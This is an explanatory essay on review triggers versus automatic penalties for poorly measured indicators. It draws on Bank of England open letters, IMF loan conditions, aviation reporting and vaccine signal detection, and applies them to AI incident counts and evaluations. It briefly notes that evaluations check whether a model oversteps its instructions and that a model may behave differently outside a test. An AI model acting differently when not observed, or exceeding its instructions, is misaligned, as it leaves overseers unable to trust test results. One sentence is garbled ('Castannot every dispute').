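# Review triggers for AI safety indicators that are late or poorly measured

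## What a review trigger is

A review trigger is a rule that requires someone to investigate when an indicator crosses a set level. An indicator is a number or a classified observation that people use as evidence about something they cannot observe directly. The rule sets no penalty for crossing that level. The investigator may find a serious problem, a harmless one-off or a fault in the data, and decides what to do only after that.

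Central banks, safety regulators and international lenders use review triggers for important quantities that they measure imperfectly or learn about late. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, writes consultation clauses on inflation into some of its loan programmes. AI safety has the same difficulty because no instrument measures how dangerous an AI model is. Governments and developers have only counts of harmful events and test results, and both are rough. Whether a review trigger suits numbers like these depends on the details of the rule, which are easier to see in an older case.

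### The Bank of England's open letter

The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, measured by the 12-month change in the Consumer Prices Index (CPI), which tracks the prices households pay. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, restates the target each year in a remit letter to the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), the nine people who set the Bank's interest rate. The current remit dates from 28 October 2026. According to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026), the Chancellor, John Healey, kept the target at 2% and expects an open letter from the Governor whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from it, meaning above 3% or below 1%.

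The remit has contained this rule since 1997. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the page that collects the correspondence, the Governor must cover:

- why inflation has moved and where it is heading
- what the committee is doing about it
- how long the return to target should take
- what trade-off the committee has made between inflation and swings in output
- how the approach serves the government's objectives

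The Bank publishes the letter with the minutes of the next MPC meeting, so that the committee has time to decide on its strategy first. If inflation is still more than a percentage point off target three months later, the Governor writes again.

Andrew Bailey, the Governor, sent one of these letters on 30 April 2026. Inflation had risen from 3.0% in February, exactly one point above target, to 3.3% in March, which exceeded the one-point limit. Bailey (2026) attributed most of the unexpected rise to motor fuel. War in the Middle East had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and between February and April the average price of petrol rose from 130 pence a litre to around 157, and diesel from 141 to 190. He also cited services inflation, which stood at 4.5%. Bank staff expected CPI inflation to average 3.1% in the second quarter and 3.3% in the third. The third-quarter figure was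 1.4 points higher than their February forecast. The committee had left its interest rate at 3.75%.

Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, replied the same day and acknowledged the forecast (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2026). The rule did not reduce the Governor's pay or powers, and it did not force interest rates up. The MPC did raise its rate to 4% on 5 November (Castañeda and Romero, *A plea to enhance the Bank of England's accountability*), but by a vote of eight to one, not because a formula required it.

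The leniency makes sense because punishing the Governor for March's figure would largely have meant punishing him for a war's effect on energy prices. The Bank has written, in an article that ABC Money summarised, that monetary policy can do nothing to stop higher energy prices from affecting households.

### The five parts

Every review trigger needs an indicator, a threshold, a duty, a reviewing body and a way to end the review. The open letter has all of these, though its reviewing body is not very independent and it is vague about how a review would end.

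The **indicator** is 12-month CPI inflation, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes every month. The Treasury sets the target and the ONS measures inflation, so the Bank has to explain a figure it has no part in measuring.

The **threshold** is the level of the indicator at which the duty begins, here anything more than one point from target. Close to the threshold, a small movement can trigger the duty. The Business Times' *UK inflation rises to five-month high before BOE decision* reports inflation of 2.9% for July 2026 and 3.1% for August, and the Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026) followed in September. It is also hard to predict how often a threshold will be crossed. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be more than a point from target perhaps 40% to 60% of the time.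 The first open letter then took ten years to arrive, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026). The Bank told MPs that the framework's designers had much rougher conditions in mind than the calm decade that followed. Conditions have since become rougher, and the Governor and Chancellor exchanged letters in December 2025, April 2026 and September 2026.

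The **duty** is to explain in public. It begins when inflation crosses the threshold, so nobody first has to decide that inflation has become worrying. The rule removes discretion over whether to look, but not over what to do afterwards. Other review triggers impose heavier duties, such as handing over records or admitting an inspector.

The **reviewing body** is the Bank itself, which is awkward because the MPC analyses its own record and the Governor signs the result. The Chancellor replies, and a copy goes to the chair of the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Bank, so outsiders examine the explanation but do not conduct their own investigation. Castañeda and Romero consider the Bank's accountability too weak. They point out that inflation reached 11.1% in 2022, when a year earlier the Bank's central forecast had it peaking at 4% to 5%, and they ask who is to answer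 for that. An open letter does not settle the question. MPs can go further than the rule requires. In September 2026 the Treasury Committee announced an inquiry into the whole framework in *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026), but no particular inflation figure triggered it.

The **endings** are the outcomes open to the reviewer. An open-letter exchange can end with the policy unchanged, a change of policy, or another letter three months later. HM Treasury's description of the procedure includes no step for a letter that fails to convince. This leaves the Governor a lot of room. He must set out the horizon for returning to target, and in his April letter Bailey wrote that inflation would return "sustainably in the medium term", without giving a date. A stricter rule would allow for escalation, which is a move to a stronger response, such as from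 a review to a binding order.

### Rules that look similar

People often run review triggers together with four other kinds of rule, which do different work.

| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Review trigger | Crossing a threshold starts an investigation, with no penalty prescribed | Inflation passes 3% and the Governor must explain why |
| Automatic sanction | A penalty or restriction follows from the crossing itself, with no judgement in between | A library charges a fixed fine for every day a book is late |
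| Hold pending review | A temporary stop begins with the crossing and lasts until the review is finished | A drug trial stops enrolling patients after an unexplained death until a safety board has examined it |
| Reporting duty | Someone must hand over information, whatever it shows | A company files its accounts every year, good or bad |
| Performance target | Someone should reach a stated level | Inflation should be 2% |

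A target and a threshold can apply to the same measure but be set at different levels. For example, inflation of 2.6% misses the Bank's target but does not require anyone to write a letter. A reporting duty supplies the data, but a company can comply with it for years without anyone reading what it files.

A hold pending review is disruptive even when the review finds nothing wrong, because the trial stays closed or the product stays off the market in the meantime. If the review has no deadline, the hold can amount to a ban, even though nobody decided to impose one.

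One rule can combine several of these. The British arrangement joins a target to a review trigger and relies on the ONS to publish the figures. An AI law could also require developers to report every serious incident within two weeks (a reporting duty) and charge a fixed fine for late reports (an automatic sanction). If one model were involved in three such incidents within a month, a regulator would open an inquiry (a review trigger), and the developer would switch off the feature concerned until the inquiry ended (a hold pending review). The fine would be for lateness, regardless of the number of incidents. A rule that punishes people for failing to report or cooperate can still be a review trigger, as long as it doesn't punish them for crossing the threshold.

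### How an indicator can mislead

Suppose you step on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and it shows 70.1, 69.6 and 70.4 kilograms, though your weight has not changed. The gap between a reading and the true value is measurement error, and when the gap varies at random people call it noise. If the scale also adds two kilograms every time, that is bias, an error in the same direction in each reading. Averaging many readings reduces noise but not bias. To correct bias, you need a better scale or you have to know about the two kilograms and subtract them.

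Reporting lag is the time between an event and its appearance in the data that the reviewer sees. An electricity bill tells you in April what you used in January. For inflation the lag is short: the ONS published the March 2026 figure on 22 April. The procedure then adds a delay of its own, because the letter waits for the next MPC meeting. HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025) is a good illustration. Inflation of 3.6% in October 2025 set off an exchange of letters dated 18 December, almost seven weeks after the month had ended. The day before, the ONS had published November's figure, which was 3.2%. Governor and Chancellor were formally corresponding about a number that a newer one had already replaced. (Both were above 3%, so here it made little difference.)

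A false alarm is a crossing without an underlying problem, such as a smoke alarm going off over burnt toast. A miss is a problem that produces no crossing, such as a fire smouldering in the loft when the only alarm is in the kitchen.

Before anyone can apply these definitions and count false alarms, someone has to write down what would count as a true one, which depends on the problem the trigger is for. In the August 2026 crossing, most of the rise in inflation came from transport, above all motor fuel, and air fares, which are highly volatile, rose 6.2% in the month, compared with 2.1% a year earlier. Core inflation, which leaves out energy, food, alcohol and tobacco, stayed at 2.6%, and services inflation stayed at 3.4%, as The Business Times reported. The alarm was real if the trigger is meant to detect households paying more, but it looks much more like a false alarm if the trigger is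 meant to detect the Bank losing control of domestic prices.

Whether an indicator is noisy or measures the wrong thing matters more than any of the definitions above. If you bought the scale in the earlier example to find out how fit you are, averaging daily readings would give you a very precise weight but tell you little about your heart. A reviewer can deal with noise by collecting more readings or waiting for two crossings in a row before acting, though either causes some delay. If the indicator measures the wrong thing, more precision does not help and may do harm, since people trust exact numbers. The only remedy is to use a different indicator or add a second one.

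Castannot every dispute about indicators is easy to classify this way, and inflation again supplies a case.

Castañeda and Romero argue that warning signs of the 2022 inflation appeared in spring 2020, when the money supply began to grow unusually fast, at an annualised rate above 19% in the three months to June. CPI inflation did not peak until October 2022. If they are right, the open-letter rule relies on an indicator that measures prices accurately but is slow to reveal policy mistakes. However, economists disagree about how well money growth predicts inflation, so replacing CPI inflation with money growth could produce false warnings instead of late ones.

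### Two AI indicators

Inflation is an easy case for a review trigger because one agency measures it by a published method on a fixed timetable, and a different body has to explain the result. Neither of the main candidates for an AI review trigger has all of these advantages.

The first candidate is the incident count. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction contributed to harm, such as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian or a patient takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice. Laws and databases define incidents differently, and some include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. People count incidents to learn how often AI systems cause harm and whether that harm is growing. Researchers and volunteers compile public databases largely from news reports, such as the AI Incident Database and the monitor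 run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Developers and the firms that use their systems also report some incidents to authorities where the law requires it. A count therefore depends on what journalists notice and what companies disclose, as well as on how much harm there is.

The second kind of indicator is the evaluation result. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model a set of hacking tasks and record the share it completes, or place it in a simulated office and see whether it goes beyond its instructions. Evaluations aim to find a dangerous ability or habit before it hurts anyone, which an incident count cannot do. Developers run many of these tests on their own models. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and non-profit groups such as METR run others, often with access that the developer has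 to grant. A developer, unlike the Governor of the Bank of England, may therefore produce the number that would put it under review. The score can be quite exact, but it describes behaviour in a test, and a model may behave differently outside one.

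## The case for and against review instead of automatic penalties

When inflation strays too far from target, the Governor of the Bank of England writes a letter and keeps his full salary. The argument for designing a rule this way has four premises:

1. The variable matters too much to ignore.
2. A crossing is only weak evidence that something is wrong.
3. Penalties based on weak evidence hit the wrong people and encourage everyone to hide or game the number.
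4. A review is cheap and produces better evidence than the crossing did.

If all of these assumptions are true, the sensible policy is to investigate every threshold crossing and penalize only what the investigation finds. But any of them could be false.

Inflation, air safety and dangerous AI models are too important to do nothing about until a better indicator comes along, but their importance alone doesn't favour a review over a penalty. Nor does it establish that a trigger is needed, because an inspector could visit everyone once a year instead. A trigger improves on scheduled visits only if a crossing helps the inspector decide where to look.

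The evidence therefore has to be weak but not worthless, and its strength varies a great deal. A speed camera reading of 50 in a 30 zone more or less proves the offence, while inflation of 3.3% during an oil shock proves very little about the Bank of England. In either case, putting numbers on the choice helps in deciding what to do.

### Two decision rules

Let *q* be the probability that there is a real problem, given that the indicator has crossed its threshold. This probability depends on how common real problems are and how well the indicator picks them out. Suppose for now that the reviewer has a rough estimate of *q*.

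A review costs *C* whether or not it finds anything. If there is a problem, finding it brings a benefit *B*. The average benefit per review is *q* times *B*, so a review is worth doing when

*qB* > *C*, or *q* > *C*/*B*.

If finding a problem is worth 50 times what a review costs, the reviewer should look into any threshold crossing with more than a 2% chance of being real.

A penalty does some good, *D*, when the recipient deserves it, and some harm, *H*, when the recipient does not. The recipient deserves it with probability *q* and does not with probability 1 − *q*. Penalising on the crossing alone is therefore worthwhile when

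*qD* > (1 − *q*)*H*, or *q* > *H*/(*D* + *H*).

If an undeserved penalty does four times as much harm as a deserved one does good, *q* has to exceed 4/5, or 80%.

When *q* is between 2% and 80%, then, a crossing justifies a review but not a penalty. If *q* is 20%, 20 of 100 crossings are real and 80 are not. Reviewing all 100 costs 100*C* and finds problems worth 1,000*C*. Penalising all 100 does 20*D* of good in the real cases and 320*D* of harm in the others. A regulator can still penalise after a review if the investigation raises the probability in a particular case above 80%, for example from 20% to 95%.

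The figures of 50 and four are only illustrations, and other values can make the range between the two rules much narrower. If reviewers find only half of the problems that exist, the threshold for review rises from 2% to 4%. If the review comes with a hold nine times as burdensome as the investigation, the total burden is ten times higher and the threshold rises from 2% to 20%. Some mistaken penalties also do little harm. If an undeserved penalty does only a quarter as much harm as a deserved one does good, a penalty is worthwhile when *q* is above 20%. With both that hold and that penalty, the two thresholds are equal, so there is no value of *q* at which a crossing justifies a review but not a penalty.

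Both rules also treat *q* as fixed and each crossing separately. People who know a penalty is coming may behave better, so fewer problems arise. This possible deterrent effect is the main reason to want automatic rules.

### How the IMF treats a missed target

The experience of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a good test of the argument because the IMF has used both hard and soft rules for decades, often in the same loan. It lends to countries that are struggling to pay for imports or service their foreign debts, and it usually pays out each loan in instalments. Its Executive Board, which represents the member countries, reviews each loan programme periodically and decides whether to release the next instalment.

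Three kinds of condition matter here. The IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality* (2002) define the first two:

- A **performance criterion** is a formal condition for the next instalment, such as a minimum level of foreign reserves. If the country misses it, the money stops unless the Board grants a waiver. The Board may do so only if it believes the programme will succeed anyway, because the miss was minor or temporary or because the government has taken corrective action.
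- An **indicative target** is a number that the Board considers when it judges the programme as a whole. A miss requires no waiver.
- A **consultation clause** sets a band around the expected path of inflation or the money supply. If the actual figure leaves the band, the government has to discuss the reasons with the IMF.

The Guidelines distinguish between the first two much as the decision rules would. The IMF uses performance criteria for variables that are critical to the programme and that staff can monitor objectively. Where economic trends are too uncertain for that, it sets an indicative target and normally turns it into a performance criterion once the uncertainty falls. It also restricts conditions to things reasonably within the government's control, which makes it less likely to penalise a country for outside events such as a foreign war.

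A performance criterion is the closest of these to an automatic sanction, but waivers soften it considerably. Ghana missed the December 2025 criterion that capped the central bank's claims on the government and public entities. MyJoyOnline's *IMF Board completes 6th and final review of ECF programme* (2026) reports that the breach was small and temporary and arose from cost-sharing in a gold-purchase scheme. The Board granted a waiver and released about $371 million, the last of a $3 billion loan.

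The Gambia's misses were larger. It missed two of seven performance criteria for the same month by a wide margin, mainly because the government overspent. According to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026), IMF staff nevertheless agreed to support the next instalment if the government first took certain agreed steps. They also agreed to increase the total loan by about $17 million to help with the effects of the war in the Middle East. The Board still had to approve the deal.

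Liberia needed no waiver because the targets it missed, two out of five, were indicative. It also missed all six of its structural benchmarks, which are deadlines for reforms. The Board completed the reviews on 28 September 2026 and unlocked around $50 million, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026).

### A target that countries missed half the time

The best evidence on whether an IMF target deserved a penalty concerns reserve money, which is cash plus the deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank. Many programmes put a ceiling on it because creating too much is thought to cause excessive inflation. The IMF's *Conditionality in Evolving Monetary Policy Regimes* (2014) covers 89 programme reviews from 25 countries that had such a target. The countries had missed it in 51% of those reviews. The miss rate reached about 90% in 2009, during the financial crisis, but ranged from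 30% to 60% in the other years of the decade.

If a miss meant that monetary policy was too loose, inflation should have exceeded the programme's forecast. In countries with inflation below 10%, staff found no such association, and the size of the miss explained less than 0.1% of the variation in inflation surprises. In countries with higher inflation, the two were loosely linked. Reserve money growth ten percentage points above the programme went with inflation about half a point above forecast, and the misses explained about 15% of the variation.

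Most of the misses occurred because central banks had acquired more foreign assets than the programme projected. Such misses could be harmless, as in Armenia in the mid-2000s. Money was flowing in from abroad, and the central bank bought foreign currency, which put more of its own currency, the dram, into circulation. It repeatedly exceeded its reserve money target, but inflation stayed low because confidence in the dram had grown and people wanted to hold more of it. Sticking to the target would have made monetary policy too tight.

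For low-inflation countries this result is worse than the argument for reviews requires. If a miss has no association with inflation overshoots, it gives no more reason to review a country's inflation policy than a target met does. The fault lay in the choice of indicator, and replacing a penalty with a review would not have fixed it. (The correlation has limits of its own. Money can still cause inflation, and the IMF staff said so. What they found was that other things, especially changes in the demand for money, were driving the differences in these data.)

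The 51% figure also combines indicative targets with performance criteria. The miss rate for performance criteria alone was about 20%. Since roughly a third of the programmes with a reserve money target made it a performance criterion, the miss rate for indicative targets was probably about two-thirds. Countries may be more likely to meet their targets when money depends on it, which would favour penalties. Or the IMF may reserve performance criteria for variables that are easier to predict, in line with its Guidelines. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

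Meeting a target can also do damage, even when nobody falsifies the data. Between 2005 and 2012 Tanzania kept closely to its money target while Kenya and Uganda moved towards steering interest rates instead. To hit a fixed quantity of money while demand for it fluctuated, Tanzania had to let the rates at which banks lend to each other swing widely. On the IMF paper's measure of volatility, Tanzania scored 286, Uganda 115 and Kenya 84. When all three countries tightened policy sharply in 2011, the rates that banks charged borrowers rose within two quarters in Kenya and Uganda but did not respond in Tanzania, perhaps because banks could not tell a deliberate rise from another random swing.

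### Consultation clauses and the hold

In 2000 the IMF began to replace money targets with an alternative, inflation consultation clauses, in countries whose central banks target inflation. A typical clause sets two bands around expected inflation. If a programme expects 5%, the inner band might run from 3% to 7% and the outer band from 2% to 8%. If inflation then reaches 7.5%, which is outside the inner band, the government consults IMF staff informally while the loan continues as normal. If it reaches 8.5%, which is outside both bands, the government has to consult the Executive Board.

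A breach of the outer band also prevents the country from drawing on the loan until the consultation has taken place and the Board has completed the programme review. The Board will complete the review only if it is satisfied that monetary policy is consistent with the programme's objectives. In the terms used earlier, the clause combines a review trigger with a hold pending review. Even if it isn't called a penalty, a delayed instalment is a serious matter for a government that came to the IMF because it was short of foreign currency.

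This makes a consultation clause more like a performance criterion than the names suggest. In both cases, crossing the limit interrupts the loan and the Board decides when to resume it. To get a waiver after missing a performance criterion, the country has to show that the miss was minor or temporary, or that it has fixed the problem. In a consultation, it can argue that the figure left the band for reasons that do not reflect badly on its policy, such as a jump in world food prices. If the Board accepts that and the outlook is sound, the government may not have to change anything.

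Splitting the clause into two bands makes sense under the decision rules. An informal talk with staff takes little effort, so it is worthwhile even when *q* is low. Interrupting a loan is much more disruptive and needs a higher *q*, and a large deviation is more likely than a small one to reflect a real policy failure.

Consultations have been fairly rare. By 2014 the IMF had used these clauses in 13 programmes with six countries. About 27% of the 70 reviews triggered a consultation, 10% with staff and 17% with the Board. That is roughly seven informal talks and twelve formal consultations, which is a manageable workload. Calculating *q* would also require knowing how many of the 19 involved a policy mistake. The six countries were not a random sample, because the IMF offered the clause to countries that had adopted inflation targeting, whose central banks could be expected to explain themselves.

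The 2014 paper proposed a similar clause for countries whose monetary policy was still developing. These countries could choose inflation or a monetary aggregate as the trigger, normally with a single band. The IMF still kept a performance criterion on foreign reserves. A country uses its reserves to pay its foreign creditors, including the IMF, so a shortfall in reserves is much closer to being the problem itself.

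Since then the IMF has kept a mixture of hard and soft rules but given more weight to review than it once did. It had already abolished performance criteria for structural reforms in 2009 and begun to assess those reforms in reviews instead. According to the IMF's *Operational Guidance Note on Program Design and Conditionality* (2024), the 2014 revision of its staff guidance added the review-based approach to monetary policy. A current IMF factsheet says that high uncertainty or limited capacity may justify greater use of indicative targets. It also says that the latest review of conditionality, in 2026, proposed programmes that respond more flexibly to shocks and concentrate on critical reforms.

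The Board concluded that review on 24 September 2026. Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era* (2026) condemned the outcome because it expects large spending cuts at the start of programmes. This objection is about how harsh the conditions are, which is separate from what should happen when a country misses one. Either a review trigger or an automatic penalty can apply to a target, however demanding or lax it is.

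### Do penalties discourage reporting?

Penalties may discourage people from reporting safety problems. Many of these problems come to light only because someone who was there decides to report them, whereas a central bank's balance sheet exists whether or not anyone wants to disclose it. Aviation has the longest experience with this problem.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their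 licences.

In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) so that pilots could report their mistakes to an agency with no power over them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days and meets other conditions, including a clean recent record. The violation can still go on the pilot's file.

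By the late 2010s NASA was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year. This shows that people will report their own errors in large numbers under the right terms, but it doesn't show how many reports the old penalties had suppressed. Air traffic grew over those decades and filing became easier. The waiver of penalties also gives a pilot who suspects that radar has already recorded his mistake a strong reason to file. NASA warns users that the reports are voluntary and cannot show how often any type of event occurs.

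In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected those who reported promptly from punishment. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or substance abuse. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government safety group. Most of the rise presumably came from controllers reporting a larger share of incidents, rather than from more incidents occurring. Immunity cannot explain all of it, however, because the new duty to report and confidentiality must also have helped.

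The Danish law removed the penalty for having an incident and also made it an offence not to report one. A controller who faces a fine whenever two aircraft come too close has a reason to keep quiet. Reporting becomes the safer choice if the fine is only for failing to report and the incident might be discovered anyway, for example through a radar recording or a colleague's report.

The IMF makes the same distinction. A country whose inflation leaves the outer band has to explain why. If it falsely reports that inflation stayed inside the band and collects its instalment, the payment counts as a breach of the rules once this is discovered, and the IMF's misreporting policy applies. The 2014 paper found no cases between 2008 and 2013 in which countries misreported reserve money or net domestic assets, a related measure of central bank lending.

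That zero is hard to reconcile with the claim that penalties encourage concealment, because many of the programmes concerned used these numbers as performance criteria. Perhaps waivers made honest reporting less risky, or a central bank's accounts are hard to fake. Some misreporting may also have gone undetected. In any case, the danger of concealment seems to depend heavily on whether an outsider can check the number. AI developers are often in the same position as the pilot, since they may be the only ones who know that a test went badly or that a model did something alarming inside the company. A penalty for bad results would give them a reason to test less.

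### When an automatic rule is better

Automatic rules are predictable, so the people subject to them can plan ahead, and parties with the same figures get the same treatment. The outcome of a review depends on who conducts it and how persuasive the party under review is.

Discretion also attracts lobbying. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a policy paper from Boston University, says that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to receive loans with less stringent conditions. This finding is about loan terms rather than missed targets, but the same Board decides both, so these countries probably sometimes get easier waivers too. An automatic rule leaves less to argue about after an indicator crosses its threshold. Interested parties can still lobby over where to set the threshold, but at that stage they may not know whom it will affect.

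The third advantage of automatic penalties is credibility. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) makes the classic argument. An authority that threatens a penalty may find, once someone has misbehaved, that carrying out the threat does more harm than good, and so relent. If everyone expects this, the threat deters nobody. The war may have entirely justified The Gambia's larger loan, but a finance minister elsewhere could still conclude that large misses are forgivable. Automatic penalties aren't always applied, as the EU's unused fines for excessive deficits show, but backing down is more conspicuous when a rule has no waiver.

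In the example with 100 crossings, penalising everybody did 300*D* more harm than good, but the automatic rule would still be better than no rule if it deterred problems worth more than that. Deterrence only works if people can avoid the penalty by behaving well. When crossings are mostly noise, careful and careless parties are penalised at nearly the same rate, so the penalty gives them little reason to be careful. A noisy indicator therefore makes more of the automatic penalties undeserved and also makes them less effective.

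An automatic rule is likely to win when most of the following are true:

- The crossing is itself the offence, or close to proof of it, as with a late filing.
- The party concerned controls whether the crossing happens.
- A mistaken penalty is small or easy to refund.
- The reviewer is too weak, slow or friendly to be trusted with a judgement.
- Waiting for a review would let serious harm continue (though a temporary hold may be enough to prevent that).

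The IMF staff reached a similar view about money targets. They advised keeping the traditional targets in countries where the commitment to low inflation often gives way to other objectives and where data are poor. Although bad measurement is supposed to be a reason for review, a reviewer who wants to know why inflation left its band needs forecasts, frequent economic data and a central bank that can analyse them. Without these, the reviewer has only the same unreliable number to work from.

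The claim that a review is cheap and produces better evidence needs qualifying. The letter or meeting may be cheap, but the IMF also pays to train central banks to take part in reviews, and the Board's reviews can delay a loan. An AI regulator would face similar costs. To find out why a developer's incident count had doubled, it would need access to the firm's logs and test records, and staff who could interpret them.

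## False alarms and missed problems

A developer's incident count can double by luck alone. Suppose a developer normally reports 4 incidents a quarter, and a regulator starts a review whenever the count reaches 8. If incidents happen independently of each other at a steady average rate *λ*, the quarterly count follows a Poisson distribution, which puts the probability of exactly *k* incidents at

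P(*k*) = *e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

With *λ* = 4, the probability of a count of 8 or more is about 5%, so a developer whose safety has not changed will set off a review roughly once every 20 quarters. If a bad update doubles the true rate to 8, the count has about a 55% chance of reaching the threshold in any one quarter, so the rule misses the doubling about 45% of the time.

### Moving the threshold

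A regulator who finds 45% alarming can lower the threshold, and one who is tired of pointless reviews can raise it. Each gets what they want at the other's expense:

| Review starts at | False alarm, per quarter | Doubling caught, per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 incidents | 21% | 81% |
| 8 incidents | 5% | 55% |
| 10 incidents | 0.8% | 28% |
| 13 incidents | 0.03% | 6% |

No row is better than another in both columns, because changing the threshold only changes where it divides the same overlapping counts. A quarter with 7 incidents might reflect bad luck for a safe developer or good luck for a dangerous one, and the regulator cannot tell which from the count.

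Better measurement reduces both errors. Suppose the 4 reported incidents are only a quarter of the 16 that really happen, and the regulator persuades the developer to report all of them. The normal count is now 16, a doubling takes it to 32, and the regulator can put the threshold halfway, at 24. False alarms fall to 3.7% a quarter and the rule catches 94% of doublings. This works because the random variation in a Poisson count grows only with the square root of its average. At an average of 4 the standard deviation is 2, so a doubling moves the average by two standard deviations. At 16 the standard deviation is 4, and a doubling moves the average by four of them. (Adding up a whole year of the original reports gives the same two averages, 16 and 32, but the regulator has to wait a year for them.)

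These figures assume that incidents occur independently and that the regulator knows their normal rate. Either assumption may be wrong. One faulty update can cause several incidents at once, which makes counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows and false alarms more common. If the regulator believes the normal rate is 4 when it is really 5, the chance of a false alarm is 13% instead of 5%.

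### How often a crossing is real

The share of crossings that are false depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the underlying problem occurs among the cases monitored. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore does not mean that 5% of crossings are false.

Take ten developers over ten years, which makes 400 developer-quarters, and suppose that the true rate doubles in 2% of them, or 8. The rule catches about 4 of these and misses about 4. The other 392 quarters produce about 20 false alarms. The regulator therefore carries out some 24 reviews and finds a real doubling in about 4 of them, or 18%. In general, if *π* is the base rate, *s* the chance of a crossing when there is a problem and *f* the chance when there is none, the probability that a crossing is real is

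*q* = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

This is the *q* in the two decision rules. In the earlier illustration, a review was justified when *q* was above 2%, and an automatic penalty when it was above 80%. A *q* of 18% is enough to justify a review but far too low to justify an automatic penalty. It is also slightly below the 20% needed when the review brings a burdensome hold.

The share of crossings that are real depends heavily on how often doublings occur, which nobody knows for AI developers. If they occur in 10% of developer-quarters, 54% of crossings are real. If they occur in 0.2%, only about 2% of crossings are real, and even a review is barely worth doing.

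Raising the threshold increases *q*, so a regulator who wanted automatic penalties could set it high enough to justify them. With a 2% base rate, that threshold is a count of 13, at which 83% of crossings are real. But the penalty would then miss 94% of doublings in the quarter they occur, so a developer with a serious problem would have little reason to fear it.

### Repeated looks and many indicators

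A single developer has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in four quarters. With ten developers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.949^10, or about 41%, in a quarter and 88% in a year. Adding indicators also raises the chance. If five unrelated indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 23% chance that at least one crosses its threshold by luck. Checking weekly instead of quarterly has the same effect, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

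Checking less often would reduce false alarms but delay the discovery of real problems. Sequential methods avoid this trade-off by setting the error rate for the whole monitoring period instead of for each check.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is the easier method to follow. The regulator chooses a reference value between the normal and the worrying rate, say 6. Each quarter, it adds the number of incidents above 6 to a running score, or subtracts the shortfall if there are fewer than 6, but the score never goes below zero. It starts a review when the score reaches 3. A developer that reports 7, 7 and 7 never reaches the simple threshold of 8, but its score goes 1, 2, 3 and a review begins. That seems right, because a developer with a true rate of 4 has only about a 1 in 700 chance of reporting 7 or more in three given quarters. A safe developer triggers a review once in 38 quarters on average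 under this CUSUM, compared with once in 20 under the simple rule. The CUSUM is slightly slower to detect a lasting doubling of the incident rate, taking 2.2 quarters on average compared with 1.8 for the simple rule.

Vaccine regulators often use another method, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the original sequential probability ratio test in 1945. As Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, explain, it requires the analyst to say in advance how large an increase in risk to look for, and a wrong guess can delay a signal or miss it. MaxSPRT removes the guess by using whichever increase best fits the data so far. If *O* is the total number of events observed and *E* the number expected, the test statistic for Poisson counts is

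LLR = *O* ln(*O*/*E*) − (*O* − *E*)

whenever *O* is greater than *E*, and zero otherwise. LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio, and it measures how much better an increased rate explains the data than the normal rate does. Eight incidents when the regulator expected 4 give an LLR of 1.5. Sixteen when it expected 8 give 3.1, because the same ratio is more convincing in a larger sample.

To set the critical value, the analyst simulates the whole monitoring period many thousands of times with no increase in risk, records the highest LLR in each run, and finds the level that no more than 5% of runs exceed. With four quarterly checks of the running total, our developer would start a review if the total reached 9 after one quarter, 15 after two, 20 after three or 26 after four. This lowers the chance of a false alarm during the year from 19% to just under 5%, but it also lowers the chance of catching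 a doubling in its first quarter from 55% to 41%.

Once the correction is in place, there is no reason to limit how often the data are checked. Silva and Kulldorff, in *Continuous versus group sequential analysis*, conclude that safety monitors should get data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive. It still helps to require a minimum number of events before a signal, so that one or two early events can't raise one by themselves. Kulldorff and Silva, in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, show that this requirement can make a test more powerful and also faster on average at the same false-alarm rate, because ruling out signals based on almost no data allows a lower critical value afterwards.

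### What became of the vaccine signals

The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several large health care organisations. For two decades it has used sequential tests on live data to compare illness rates in recently vaccinated people with those in a comparison group. A result above the critical value, called a signal, leads to an investigation, so the system is effectively a review trigger.

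*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports on the first years of weekly vaccine monitoring in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which covered 9.2 million people a year. Over three years, researchers monitored five vaccines for five to seven possible side effects each. Ten signals appeared, and investigation showed that one was real and nine were spurious.

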